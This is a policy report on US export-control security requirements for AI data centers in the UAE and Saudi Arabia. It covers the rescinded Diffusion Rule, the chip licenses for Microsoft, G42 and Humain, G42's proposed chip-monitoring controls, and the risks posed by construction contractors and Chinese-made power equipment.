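The one-line supply-chain requirement was that applicants outline a plan to "prevent PRC-origin equipment entering the data-center environment" and ensure that "no PRC vendors are in the supply chain" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China).

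Read literally, this covers almost everything, and few large data centers anywhere could comply. A Chinese-made chiller, backup battery or security camera is equipment of Chinese origin, and a data-center environment presumably includes its cooling and power. The wording on vendors also covers the makers of parts inside American-branded servers.

BIS may have meant something narrower. Its explanation of the rule, in the same notice, described a plan to keep out "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors," which suggests a list of banned products and companies. The broad reading covered building equipment, while the narrow one might have covered little beyond products that other US rules already restricted. An operator choosing a cooling system could not tell which reading applied.

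Construction workers were even less clearly covered. The question about access concerned employees and did not mention a contractor's staff. A Chinese construction company might have counted as a vendor, but the rule did not define the term. The condition on people working for countries of concern, which BIS offered only as an example, could have kept out a Chinese state contractor's crew.

An operator could apply before finishing a data hall, because the form asked where the chips "will be housed." Officials could then have reviewed the plans during construction and visited the site before granting approval. But the rule did not require a visit at that stage, or any record of who installed the cables. The half-yearly reports covered chips and customers, so BIS would have learned of a new cooling contractor only if the operator considered the change material.

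### The January 2025 security requirements

The Diffusion Rule's security standards, set out in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, were much more specific and covered the operator together with its parents and subsidiaries. This wider coverage mattered for G42, whose China fund had passed to its sister company Lunate. The guidelines required an operator and its parents to follow US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if they were US persons. Those restrictions also require a US parent to restrain the foreign companies it controls, so they might have applied to Lunate through Royal Group, though only for new investments.

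An outside assessor would have had to certify each site every year against FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's program for approving unclassified cloud services. That level includes about 400 controls from the NIST catalogue, of which G42 told CSIS it had voluntarily adopted more than 100. The assessor would have had to come from a FedRAMP-recognized list and to have already certified a cloud provider at that level. Certification would have been stronger evidence than a company's own account, although the operator would presumably still have chosen and paid the assessor.

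The guidelines also protected the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and closely reviewed. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A busy AI service would easily exceed that rate, so the stricter interface requirements would have applied to many normal uses.

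#### Suppliers and building equipment

The January text replaced the broad language about Chinese equipment with narrower tests. An operator had to show it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and certain advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It had to do the same for equipment and services on a US Federal Communications Commission list of security threats. At the time, the list included Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, as well as Hikvision and Dahua cameras used for security purposes.

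The location of a manufacturer's headquarters is easier to check than the origin of every part. A Huawei switch would fail the rule, but one that an American company had assembled in China could pass. Among building equipment, the rule most clearly covered security cameras. The guidelines did not name chillers, generators, batteries or the computers that control them.

BIS changed the application form to match. The October version of *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* had required the supply-chain plan to "prevent" Chinese equipment generally. The new version required the plan to "limit" the Chinese equipment specified in the guidelines. This was more realistic, but it removed a possible basis for challenging Chinese building systems.

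Another provision could cover construction companies. It required operators to notify the US government of "all cooperative activities, such as joint ventures," with companies headquartered in D:5 countries. A joint venture with a Chinese builder would qualify, and an ordinary construction contract might. The text did not prohibit such work, however.

#### The building itself

All approved data centers needed a windowless server area and either a roving guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. For perimeter walls, emergency exits and intrusion alarms, the guidelines cited a Department of Defense (2023) manual on rooms for classified information. The manual requires, for example, that emergency exits have no handle or lock on the outside and have an alarm that works at all hours.

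The same manual also has construction rules, which BIS did not cite. Outside the United States, the official who approves a secure facility may control how builders buy, ship and store materials, and who has access to those materials on site. Planners must consider whether Americans with security clearances should do the finishing work. A site security manager has access at any hour and inspects the work as it proceeds. Approved staff may photograph walls and ducts before workers cover them.

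Those photographs guard against an installer hiding a cable or device where a later inspector cannot see it. The Diffusion Rule adopted the requirements for the finished building but did not require the photographs. Cost is a likely reason. The Defense Department warns that such construction measures may significantly raise costs, and its guidance covers secure rooms and buildings that are usually far smaller than a data-center campus.

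One BIS provision required some operators to give 60 days' notice of "any planned construction or installations of data centers" in a country they had not previously reported. BIS could respond with extra conditions, which might have included rules for builders. But the notice requirement concerned the choice of country, and operators did not have to identify their contractors.

#### Workers and visitors

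The personnel provisions came closest to covering contractors, because they applied to everyone with access to the facility, whoever employed them. The operator needed a plan for vetting all of them and had to make further checks before allowing anyone in unescorted. Vetting categories included people on US sanctions lists. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country, or for an Entity List company, "should be excluded from consideration." Past work for any other company headquartered in a D:5 country called for additional vetting.

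This differed from both of the tests that reporters had described for the first UAE sites, because it depended on a person's whole employment history:

- A Chinese citizen who had spent a career at a French cooling company could qualify for unescorted access.
- An Indian electrician employed by a Chinese contractor would need additional vetting, and would be excluded if the contractor was on the Entity List.
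- A former public-school teacher from Lebanon or Sudan would be excluded on a literal reading, because both countries are in Group D:5 and the rule did not distinguish among government jobs.

The rule also depended on job histories that an employer in Abu Dhabi may find hard to confirm.

The rule did not say whether an unfinished hall counted as a data center. On a campus that opened in stages, it would clearly have covered electricians entering a working hall, but might not have covered the same crew in an unfinished hall next door. Workers could also enter under escort. This is practical for a visitor or a single technician, but one guard cannot check every connection made by twenty cable installers. The NIST controls that BIS cited also set duties for outside contractors, though mainly for those who work on computer systems.

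Chips had stronger protection on the way to the site. The operator had to agree on a security plan with the chip provider, keep an unbroken record of who held the shipment, inspect it on arrival and report theft or tampering within 30 days. No similar chain-of-custody requirement applied to power equipment or cables.

### Microsoft and G42 under the two kinds of approval

The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups by access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 allies and partners had nearly unrestricted access, while Macau and the D:5 countries had almost none. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the large middle group, where a data-center operator could seek one of two approvals, depending on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

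A company from the first group, such as Microsoft, could become a Universal Validated End User and build in many countries under a single approval. A company from the middle group, such as G42, could become a National Validated End User but needed a separate approval for each country.

| Matter | Microsoft, as a Universal user | G42, as a National user |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One approval for many countries | One approval per country |
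| Limits on computing power | At least 50 percent in the United States, at most 25 percent outside the first group, and at most 7 percent in any one country there | Caps set by quarter |
| Agreement between governments | Not required for approval | Required |
| Customer list in the application | Not required | Required |
| Proof that chips remain in the approved country | Not required in the application | Required |

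The limits on Microsoft would have left it plenty of room in the UAE. Its licenses under Biden allowed the equivalent of about 7,000 H100 chips there. Those chips would have exceeded the 7 percent limit only if Microsoft had owned fewer than 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, and it owned many more.

BIS meant to hold G42 back by setting the company's caps about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size the agency expected the most advanced models to require, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The UAE would also have had to maintain an agreement with Washington. If either government had withdrawn, G42 could have lost its approval and Microsoft could have lost its right to operate in the country.

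BIS suggested checking that chips had stayed in place by measuring how quickly they responded to a signal from a secure server nearby. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the responding machine no more than about 200 kilometers away. The test can reveal that chips have left the country but not who is using them.

As partners, Microsoft and G42 could have chosen between two sets of limits by deciding which of them bought the chips. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a Census Bureau notice to exporters, the universal approval was for data centers that own their computing capacity. Chips that Microsoft bought for a hall in Abu Dhabi would count toward its 7 percent limit, while chips that G42 bought to rent capacity to Microsoft would count toward G42's cap, because Microsoft holds only a minority stake in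 G42.

The rule also gave American companies an advantage in storing model weights. In the UAE, an approved operator could store the weights of the most advanced closed models only in a facility that a company from the first group owned or operated. A site run entirely by G42 would not qualify. A site where G42 owned the building and Microsoft ran the cloud would qualify only if running the cloud counted as operating the facility. Neither company could train such a model in the UAE without further permission, though both could run finished models, which was the use they had described to CSIS.

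### Arguments over the published standards

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies time to prepare, noting that US export law requires rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely." Predictability matters in construction because walls and cabling are expensive to change. An operator that knows in advance that it needs windowless halls and approved network equipment can design for them, but one subject to private license conditions may learn of a requirement only after signing contracts.

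Written standards also let outsiders compare companies. A G42 executive had complained that rivals with looser controls were winning customers. The Diffusion Rule partly addressed this by applying the same building, computer-security and personnel standards to both kinds of approved operator. G42 would still have faced tighter caps and more disclosure than Microsoft. US courts and regulators can reach Microsoft more easily, which gave Washington a reason for the difference.

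The compliance burden was a serious objection. Gibson Dunn called the process for national approval intensive and noted that the criteria filled more than two pages of small print. For the October 2024 program, BIS had relied on a paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, a general figure for its application system. Writing a cybersecurity plan and checking every supplier would take far longer, and an American cloud company could spread the work over many more sites than a new Gulf operator.

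The caps caused wider resentment because the middle group also included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union. Under ordinary licenses, each country in the group was allotted the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 through 2027. Based on CSIS's estimate of how many chips a data center holds, that would fill roughly 100 megawatts of capacity, one-fiftieth of the campus later announced for Abu Dhabi. Exports to approved national operators did not count toward the allotment, so a country with large data center plans had a strong reason to seek approval for its companies.

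These objections are much stronger against the caps than against the security standards. A government could require annual outside assessments and checks on suppliers without limiting how many chips an ally may buy. The Diffusion Rule combined the two, and the administration that rejected the caps also stopped enforcing the standards.

### The May 2025 rescission and what remains

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the agency told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

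Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, and with its paragraphs on site security, AI cybersecurity and personnel from January 15, 2026. No Gulf data center therefore ever had to meet the published standards for guards, exits, outside assessments or worker vetting, although private licenses may have imposed similar conditions.

The January 2025 rule remained in the federal code after BIS gave instructions not to enforce it. A copy of the code dated August 26, 2026, still contained the full security guidelines, and a copy from that June contained the amended application form. In July, the eCFR, the official online edition of the code, still listed the Validated End User program. BIS's instruction did not restore the older wording, and the announcement did not make clear whether officials would judge a new application by the January 2025 text, the October 2024 version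 or something else.

BIS appears never to have approved an operator in the Gulf under the data-center program in its October 2024 rule. It had expected ten applications to the program. BIS publishes a list of approved companies, and the version printed with the rule named only companies in China and India, which were approved under the older program. Neither BIS nor any operator is known to have announced a data-center approval since. Microsoft said its chips in the UAE were covered by individual export licenses, and in July 2026 BIS used a separate list of named companies to exempt G42 and others from licensing.

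## May 2025 to June 2026: The Abu Dhabi campus and its chip approvals

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 5 gigawatts, it would have more than 200 times the capacity of the data center that CSIS had toured the previous October. The two governments promised strong security but published almost no detail. The Commerce Department took four months to license any chips for the UAE under the new agreement, and six months to license any for G42.

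### What the two governments agreed

In the US Commerce Department's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States promised to support the campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, "while meeting robust US security standards." The framework does not identify those standards. BIS had just stopped enforcing the only detailed ones it had published for foreign data centers, so a builder in Abu Dhabi could not look up what the phrase required.

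The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes two further commitments. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology. The first commitment is economic, and the second affects any particular building only indirectly, through Emirati law. At a meeting in March 2026, officials of both countries agreed to keep working on export controls and investment screening, according to Bloomberg Government.

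Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that American companies would operate the data centers and offer "American-managed cloud services" across the region. American operation and the promised checks on customers addressed chip diversion and remote use. None of the official texts from that week mentions construction contractors, building equipment or Chinese suppliers.

### The plan for the campus

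The U.S. Department of Commerce described a 10-square-mile site running on nuclear, solar and gas power. American cloud companies would use it to serve customers within 3,200 kilometers, where nearly half the world's population lives.

OpenAI is the main tenant of the campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a post on the website of Emirati president Mohamed bin Zayed, describes a plan in which G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, Cisco provides networking and security products, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is a partner.

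In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expected 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The UAE Embassy now gives 500 megawatts for the same year without explaining the difference, though it may be counting other parts of the campus. As of June 2026, the first phase was still due to open before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that, three months later, six people told Reuters the UAE was quietly revising the plans for the whole campus because of the Iran war.

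G42 was already building the campus when it received its chip license in November 2025, so some design and construction came before the license conditions. If those conditions included requirements for the building, G42 might have had to change what it had already designed or built.

### Why the chips were slow to follow

Reuters' sources said in May 2025 that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The official announcements gave no number. Bloomberg's sources later said that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, according to *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That share would be about 100,000 chips a year, roughly what the sources said an earlier version of the plan had allowed for the whole country.

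Investment was one cause of the delay. The UAE was to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips, and a US official said the first licenses came only after the UAE had made concrete investment plans. Security was also a cause, as some officials thought the May agreement lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions. They also thought the administration had received too little in return for the larger number of chips. Rachel Ziemba, a geopolitical risk analyst quoted by Semafor, said the administration may also have had "bandwidth issues." Because the licenses depended on both investment and security, outsiders can't tell from a delay whether BIS was unhappy with a site's protections or was waiting for an investment plan.

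By early October 2025, BIS had approved the first licenses, which let Oracle and other US firms use several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in the UAE. It had approved no chips for G42. This was consistent with Lutnick's statement to lawmakers soon after the May trip that allies could buy AI chips as long as an approved American operator ran the data center and the cloud service connected to it. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, expected American cloud companies to own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE.

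An American operator controls which customers get access and is easier for US authorities to punish. But it does much less to reduce the risks of construction, because G42 builds the campus for both American and Emirati users. Oracle can choose its own servers and administrators, but G42's contractors install the building's power lines and cooling before Oracle moves in.

Other American companies do not automatically take on the duties in Microsoft's contract with G42, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Chavez concluded that the contract appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's facilities. A joint compliance committee of the two companies is supposed to review that work every quarter. Stargate UAE had no such contract as of October 2025, so any security duties on Oracle or OpenAI there had to come from export licenses, the agreement between the US and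 UAE governments, or private contracts.

### What Microsoft disclosed in November 2025

Microsoft has said more about its licenses than any other company in the UAE, although it has not published their conditions. In a November 2025 post, Microsoft wrote that it was the first company to obtain licenses for the country under the Trump administration. The Commerce Department approved them in September, allowing Microsoft to ship GB300 chips with the computing power of 60,400 A100s, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 A100s it had built up under the Biden administration.

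These are units of computing power, and the number of physical chips is much smaller. One GB300 processor is about eight times as fast as an A100, based on Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in training. By that measure, the September licenses covered roughly 7,500 GB300s. Microsoft's total computing power in the UAE would still almost quadruple.

Microsoft wrote that it had done "substantial work" to meet the cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions of its Biden-era licenses. It said the September licenses were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards." The word "updated" suggests that BIS had changed its terms since 2024, but Microsoft gave no example. Microsoft also wrote that it had built a compliance system for the assurance agreement, using industry best practices and auditing standards, but it did not name an auditor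 or describe any findings.

In an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), Microsoft president Brad Smith described efforts to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, so the license conditions probably covered the site as well as the computers. He also said Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE: "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were." That shortage would have given Microsoft a strong reason to accept whatever conditions BIS set.

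Smith expected G42 to get its own licenses eventually, once more people in Washington knew what steps it had taken. He knows those steps better than most outsiders, but he also sits on G42's board.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. G42's share was at least four times the computing power in Microsoft's September licenses. It was also about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 reportedly stood to receive. The word "equivalent" allows for other products, and G42 said the decision would also support its work with the American chip companies AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras.

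The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list the requirements. The department wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. BIS may have been explaining settled terms, or it may still have been working some of them out after announcing the approvals.

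*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report by Hawkins, cites sources who said the agreements with the two countries included terms against diverting technology to foreign adversaries. The sources declined to describe the security conditions in the licenses. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but neither Commerce nor the sources confirmed that its license required this.

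BIS had given its first licenses under the May agreement only to American companies, but now an Emirati company could buy the chips itself. Lutnick had said that allies could buy chips if an approved American operator ran the data center, and an unpublished condition may still require such an operator. G42 (2025) wrote the next day that it was building Stargate UAE "for OpenAI," which is consistent with such a condition but does not prove that one exists.

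### How much power 35,000 chips need

Converting the November approval from a number of processors into megawatts, the unit used in announcements about the campus, shows how much of the campus the approved chips could fill.

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72. Each rack typically draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a hardware seller's summary. The estimate below uses the higher figure. The last two rows rely on assumptions because G42 has not published the campus's design figures.

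| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Racks needed | 72 processors in each | 487 racks |
| Power for the racks | 140 kilowatts each | 68 megawatts |
| Storage and networking outside the racks | 10 percent more | 75 megawatts |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 30 percent more | 98 megawatts |

The 35,000 chips would therefore use about half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, a tenth of its full gigawatt and 2 percent of the planned campus's capacity. The total would be 90 megawatts if cooling and losses added 20 percent, and about 113 if they added 50 percent. The processors alone would use at most 49 megawatts, based on the maximum of 1,400 watts each that SemiAnalysis lists.

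Published estimates of how many chips a full gigawatt could support differ widely. At the rate in the table, it would support about 360,000 GB300s. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, gives roughly 500,000 chips, which allows 2 kilowatts for each, barely more than a GB300 uses inside its rack. Lennart Heim of RAND reached the same ratio for the B200, an earlier Nvidia chip. He estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of them, according to *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) in The National. Chavez gives about 100,000 GB300s for the first gigawatt. At the table's rate, those would use less than 300 megawatts, so his figure seems to fit an early stage better than the finished cluster.

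It is also unclear whether Commerce counted single processors or modules. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two processors to a central processing unit, and each 72-processor rack holds 36 of these modules. If Commerce meant modules, G42 could buy 70,000 processors, which would need about 195 megawatts, nearly all of the first 200. The department's wording, "Blackwell chips (GB300s)," suggests single processors. However, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the approval gave G42 the chips it needed for the first phase. That could still be true of single processors if chips licensed to Oracle or another American company fill the remaining space. An inspector would need to know which unit Commerce meant before counting serial numbers.

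Talal Al Kaissi, the G42 executive who had negotiated with Commerce, told Semafor that the campus was "going to require a lot more." At 35,000 chips per approval, G42 would have needed dozens of further approvals to fill the campus, and BIS could have checked the company's conduct before granting each one. The July 2026 rule largely removed those checkpoints for the companies it named.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

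G42 said in November 2025 that it would use the newly licensed chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, the controls for areas that hold US chips. The UAE's ambassador in Washington had introduced the idea that May. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), he described it as applying to "approved UAE organizations acquiring regulated U.S. technologies." Under that description, the controls might not cover chips that Oracle owns in a hall G42 built.

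In February 2026 G42 published a short list of the controls, without saying how it carries them out.

The list starts with physical and logical access. Physical controls, such as locked doors and guards, limit who can reach a server, and logical controls limit who can log in to it. A site needs both, because an administrator in another country can copy data remotely and a technician can remove a drive without a password. G42 has not said who approves badges and accounts, or whether an American partner can refuse one.

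The February list next includes personnel screening and "strict authorization protocols." Screening happens before someone starts work, and authorization then limits that person to certain rooms or systems. The list does not mention nationality, employers or work history, although Semafor's sources had described a ban on Chinese nationals at G42's data centers. It also does not specify whether the screening covers construction crews or begins only when the regulated area opens. If it begins only then, the people who wired a hall could finish and leave before any screening began.

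Continuous monitoring and logging should produce a record of who entered, who logged in and what the machines did. The record is much more useful if an outsider gets a copy before anyone at the company can edit it. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight" by both governments. He did not name the auditors or say whether the public would see their findings.

The last item is segregation, which keeps the regulated chips apart from G42's other computing and lets the company run ordinary business nearby under looser rules. Deciding where the boundary lies is difficult. Two halls can have separate doors and networks but share a cooling plant, a power substation or a fiber-optic cable duct. If the regulated area ends at the server hall door, it excludes the equipment that keeps the servers running.

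G42 says the controls align with American cybersecurity standards, including the "principles" of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. This is weaker assurance than the yearly outside certification the Diffusion Rule would have required, because a company can follow the catalogue's principles and still leave out many of its controls.

Official statements also differ on who has approved the environment. In November 2025 G42 described it as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The Commerce Department's announcement did not mention it. BIS may have reviewed the controls as part of G42's license application, which would explain G42's wording, but no published BIS document confirms such a review.

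### The common operating picture

On February 23, 2026, G42 announced that it intended to build a system for monitoring American chips, which it called a "common operating picture." Three months earlier, it had written that the chip approvals built on a common operating picture developed by the United States and the UAE, but there the phrase seems to have meant a shared understanding between the two governments.

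One part would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them. G42 has not publicly chosen a method. The signal-delay test that BIS suggested in 2025, with a two-millisecond limit, could detect a chip in China but might miss one in a Dubai warehouse, because Dubai is less than 200 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. A site would still need either a much tighter time limit or people to check serial numbers.

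Another part would use cryptography to track what the chips are used for, down to the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. G42 has not published a design. In one possible design, each server would sign a record of every job with a secret key and link each record to the previous one, so an auditor could detect altered or deleted records. The records would show how much computing each customer account used, but not whether the person behind the account had given a real name. A customer barred by US rules could rent capacity through a company in a permitted country, and the signatures would still be valid.

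Designers would also have to decide how much the records reveal. Token counts would protect customers' privacy but give investigators little evidence of what the work was for. Recording the text would help investigators but alarm businesses that use the service. Designers would also have to decide who holds the signing keys, because an operator that controls both the keys and the servers could create false records.

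G42 last promised that the system would "enable structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities," which could mean anything from a live feed at BIS to a quarterly meeting. The next day, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, went further. He told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly using G42's clusters, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

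Helberg also called the arrangement voluntary. That makes it harder to enforce than a license condition, since G42 might be able to stop using the system without breaking its license. But if G42 promised in a license application to use the system, BIS could treat that promise as part of the basis for the license. No public source shows whether G42 made such a promise.

| Control | Latest public status | Source |
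|---|---|---|
| Regulated Technology Environment | Operational, according to the State Department | Bloomberg Government |
| Outside audits of the environment | Promised in May 2025, with no published results | Al Otaiba |
| Checks on chip location | Intended | G42 |
| Cryptographic tracking of use | Intended in February 2026, later described as part of a pilot | G42, UAE Embassy |
| Regular channels to regulators | Intended | G42 |

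Even a finished system would reveal little about the building. If an installer had fitted a device that copies traffic from a fiber-optic cable between two halls, the chips would still report the correct location, the approved customer and a normal number of tokens. A hidden way into the cooling controls would also leave no trace in the chip records until someone used it and the servers overheated. Monitoring begins when the chips are switched on, after builders have closed most of the walls over the cables. An inspector would need construction records to find out who installed those cables, and G42 has not said the system will include them.

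### Official praise and the case for publishing the conditions

The May 2025 framework called for a joint working group within 30 days. The group first met more than ten months later, on March 26, 2026. Helberg and the Emirati investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, chaired the meeting. Officials from the US Commerce, Energy, Defense and Treasury departments took part, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

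Afterwards the State Department wrote that both sides regarded the Regulated Technology Environment as a "gold-standard framework." A G42 spokesperson had used the same term for the company's security in October 2025, while G42 was still seeking its licenses. The praise shows that senior American diplomats were willing to endorse the controls publicly, but it is weaker evidence that the controls work, because the department released no test results and has an interest in the partnership's success.

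The State Department's account also said G42 was improving the environment "in line with jointly agreed security and governance requirements." The two governments had therefore agreed on requirements by the spring of 2026 and had chosen not to publish them. In May, Al Otaiba confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE. He did not say which company had received them or which site they were for.

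Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 that the Commerce Department should publish its requirements for G42 and Humain. He wrote that this would give chipmakers and data-center operators enough certainty to invest and hold all trusted partners to the same rules on site security, cybersecurity and technology leaks. He also wanted a set timetable for delivery after approval, since chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. Soliman supports large exports to the Gulf, so his reasons for wanting published requirements are quite different from those of the officials who thought the May agreement too vague, though a written standard would serve both better.

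The government has some reason for secrecy, since a full license might disclose commercial terms or a site's weak points, and private conditions are easier to adjust for each company. But in January 2025 BIS published detailed requirements for guards, exits, suppliers and staff without revealing the layout of any building. It could also publish the Gulf requirements while keeping floor plans and inspection reports confidential. Contractors bidding for work on the campus could then read the rules before ordering equipment.

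## 2025 to 2026: Checking contractors, building equipment and workers

By December 2025, more than 5,000 people were building the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). They had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete and put up steelwork weighing one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower. Private license conditions may have applied to some of these workers, but no published US rule then being enforced explained how to check the workers, their employers or the building equipment they were installing.

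### Who is building the sites

Khazna is developing Stargate UAE, as G42 (2025) confirmed in an October construction update. One of the companies hired to build it is ALEC Holdings, a subsidiary of Dubai's sovereign investment fund, the Investment Corporation of Dubai. ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the structures were up and that mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW*. Mechanical and electrical crews matter a lot for security because they install the power lines, cooling pipes and often the cable routes. South Korea has also agreed to help build a power grid for the project, Semafor reported.

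Khazna also develops Microsoft's sites. In late 2024, according to CSIS, Khazna and G42 were building two 30-megawatt data centers and the 100-megawatt data center in Ajman for Microsoft. Khazna allowed 15 to 18 months for the Ajman building, which leaves little time to investigate a subcontractor before its crew starts. Microsoft and G42 later announced another 200 megawatts, again through Khazna, but didn't name any builders.

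Humain has spread its work in Saudi Arabia across more companies:

- **Riyadh, with Center3:** The Egyptian builder Hassan Allam Construction and India's Sterling & Wilson won a contract worth about $200 million for the first 16.2 megawatts of a site that Humain is developing with Center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecom group STC. They have 16 months to do the civil, mechanical, electrical and plumbing work, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026).
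- **Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS):** This Saudi technology company has a Humain contract that grew from 50 to 250 megawatts and is now worth more than $2.3 billion. El Chmouri and Sazonov (2026), in *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*, put that at about seven times the company's 2025 revenue.
- **AirTrunk:** The Asia-Pacific data-center company agreed to work with Humain on a campus costing about $3 billion, according to Saudi Gulf Projects' *HUMAIN and AirTrunk to Build $3 Billion Data Centers in Saudi Arabia* (2025).
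- **Oxagon:** Humain's partner at this industrial city on the Red Sea is DataVolt. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* identifies DataVolt's owner as Vision Invest, a Saudi developer that also has the utility company Acwa Power in its portfolio.
- **East Riyadh:** Humain plans a 6-gigawatt campus on 24 square kilometers. It had chosen a contractor for the infrastructure by late September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October it was seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt data center in the same district, at an estimated cost of $1 billion, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported.

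None of the companies named here is Chinese, but public announcements usually name no company below the main contractor. That contractor hires a mechanical and electrical firm, which hires a cabling specialist, which may rent its electricians from a labor-supply company. The person who connects a cable can therefore be four contracts away from Khazna or Humain. Outsiders can sometimes guess which company is next in the chain. For example, the builder Group AMANA (2025) signed a memorandum with MIS to collaborate on Saudi data centers, but that doesn't show that AMANA is building anything for Humain.

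Humain awarded the infrastructure contract in east Riyadh through early contractor involvement, in which several firms submit methods and designs before Humain picks one team to build, according to MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026). This lets Humain investigate the bidders before the design is final, but the losing bidders may leave with detailed knowledge of the site.

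### Chinese equipment in the power supply

Chinese companies supply much of Abu Dhabi's largest solar project. In January 2025 Masdar, the emirate's state-backed renewable energy company, chose China's POWERCHINA and India's Larsen & Toubro as the preferred contractors to build it (Masdar, 2025). Masdar chose the Chinese manufacturers Jinko Solar and JA Solar to supply the solar panels and China's CATL to supply the batteries. Earlier that month, the US Defense Department had put CATL on its list of companies linked to the Chinese military, a description CATL disputes. The list mainly affects the department's own contracting and did not stop Masdar from buying CATL's batteries.

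The project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. In May 2026 another Chinese company, Sungrow (2026), announced that it would provide 7.5 gigawatt-hours of the batteries, about 40 percent of the total. It will also supply 2.6 gigawatts of inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Sungrow was not on Masdar's January 2025 list of suppliers, so vetting only the companies on that list would have missed it.

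Sungrow listed "emerging digital infrastructure" among the project's future users but did not mention the AI campus, and no known contract reserves the project's electricity for the campus. The two are probably connected through the grid. The campus's planned power sources include nuclear energy, and electricity from the UAE's nuclear plant, far to the west of Abu Dhabi city, has to travel over the national network. If the campus draws on that network, it will share the network with Masdar's project from 2027.

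Inverters and large batteries pose more of a risk than solar panels because they run software and often accept commands over a network. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries, though its sources did not name the manufacturers. Someone who controlled enough inverters could disconnect a large amount of power at once and destabilize the grid. This would not give them access to the campus's servers, and a data center can run on its own batteries and generators during a power cut. Who makes that backup equipment therefore matters more than who makes the inverters at a distant solar farm.

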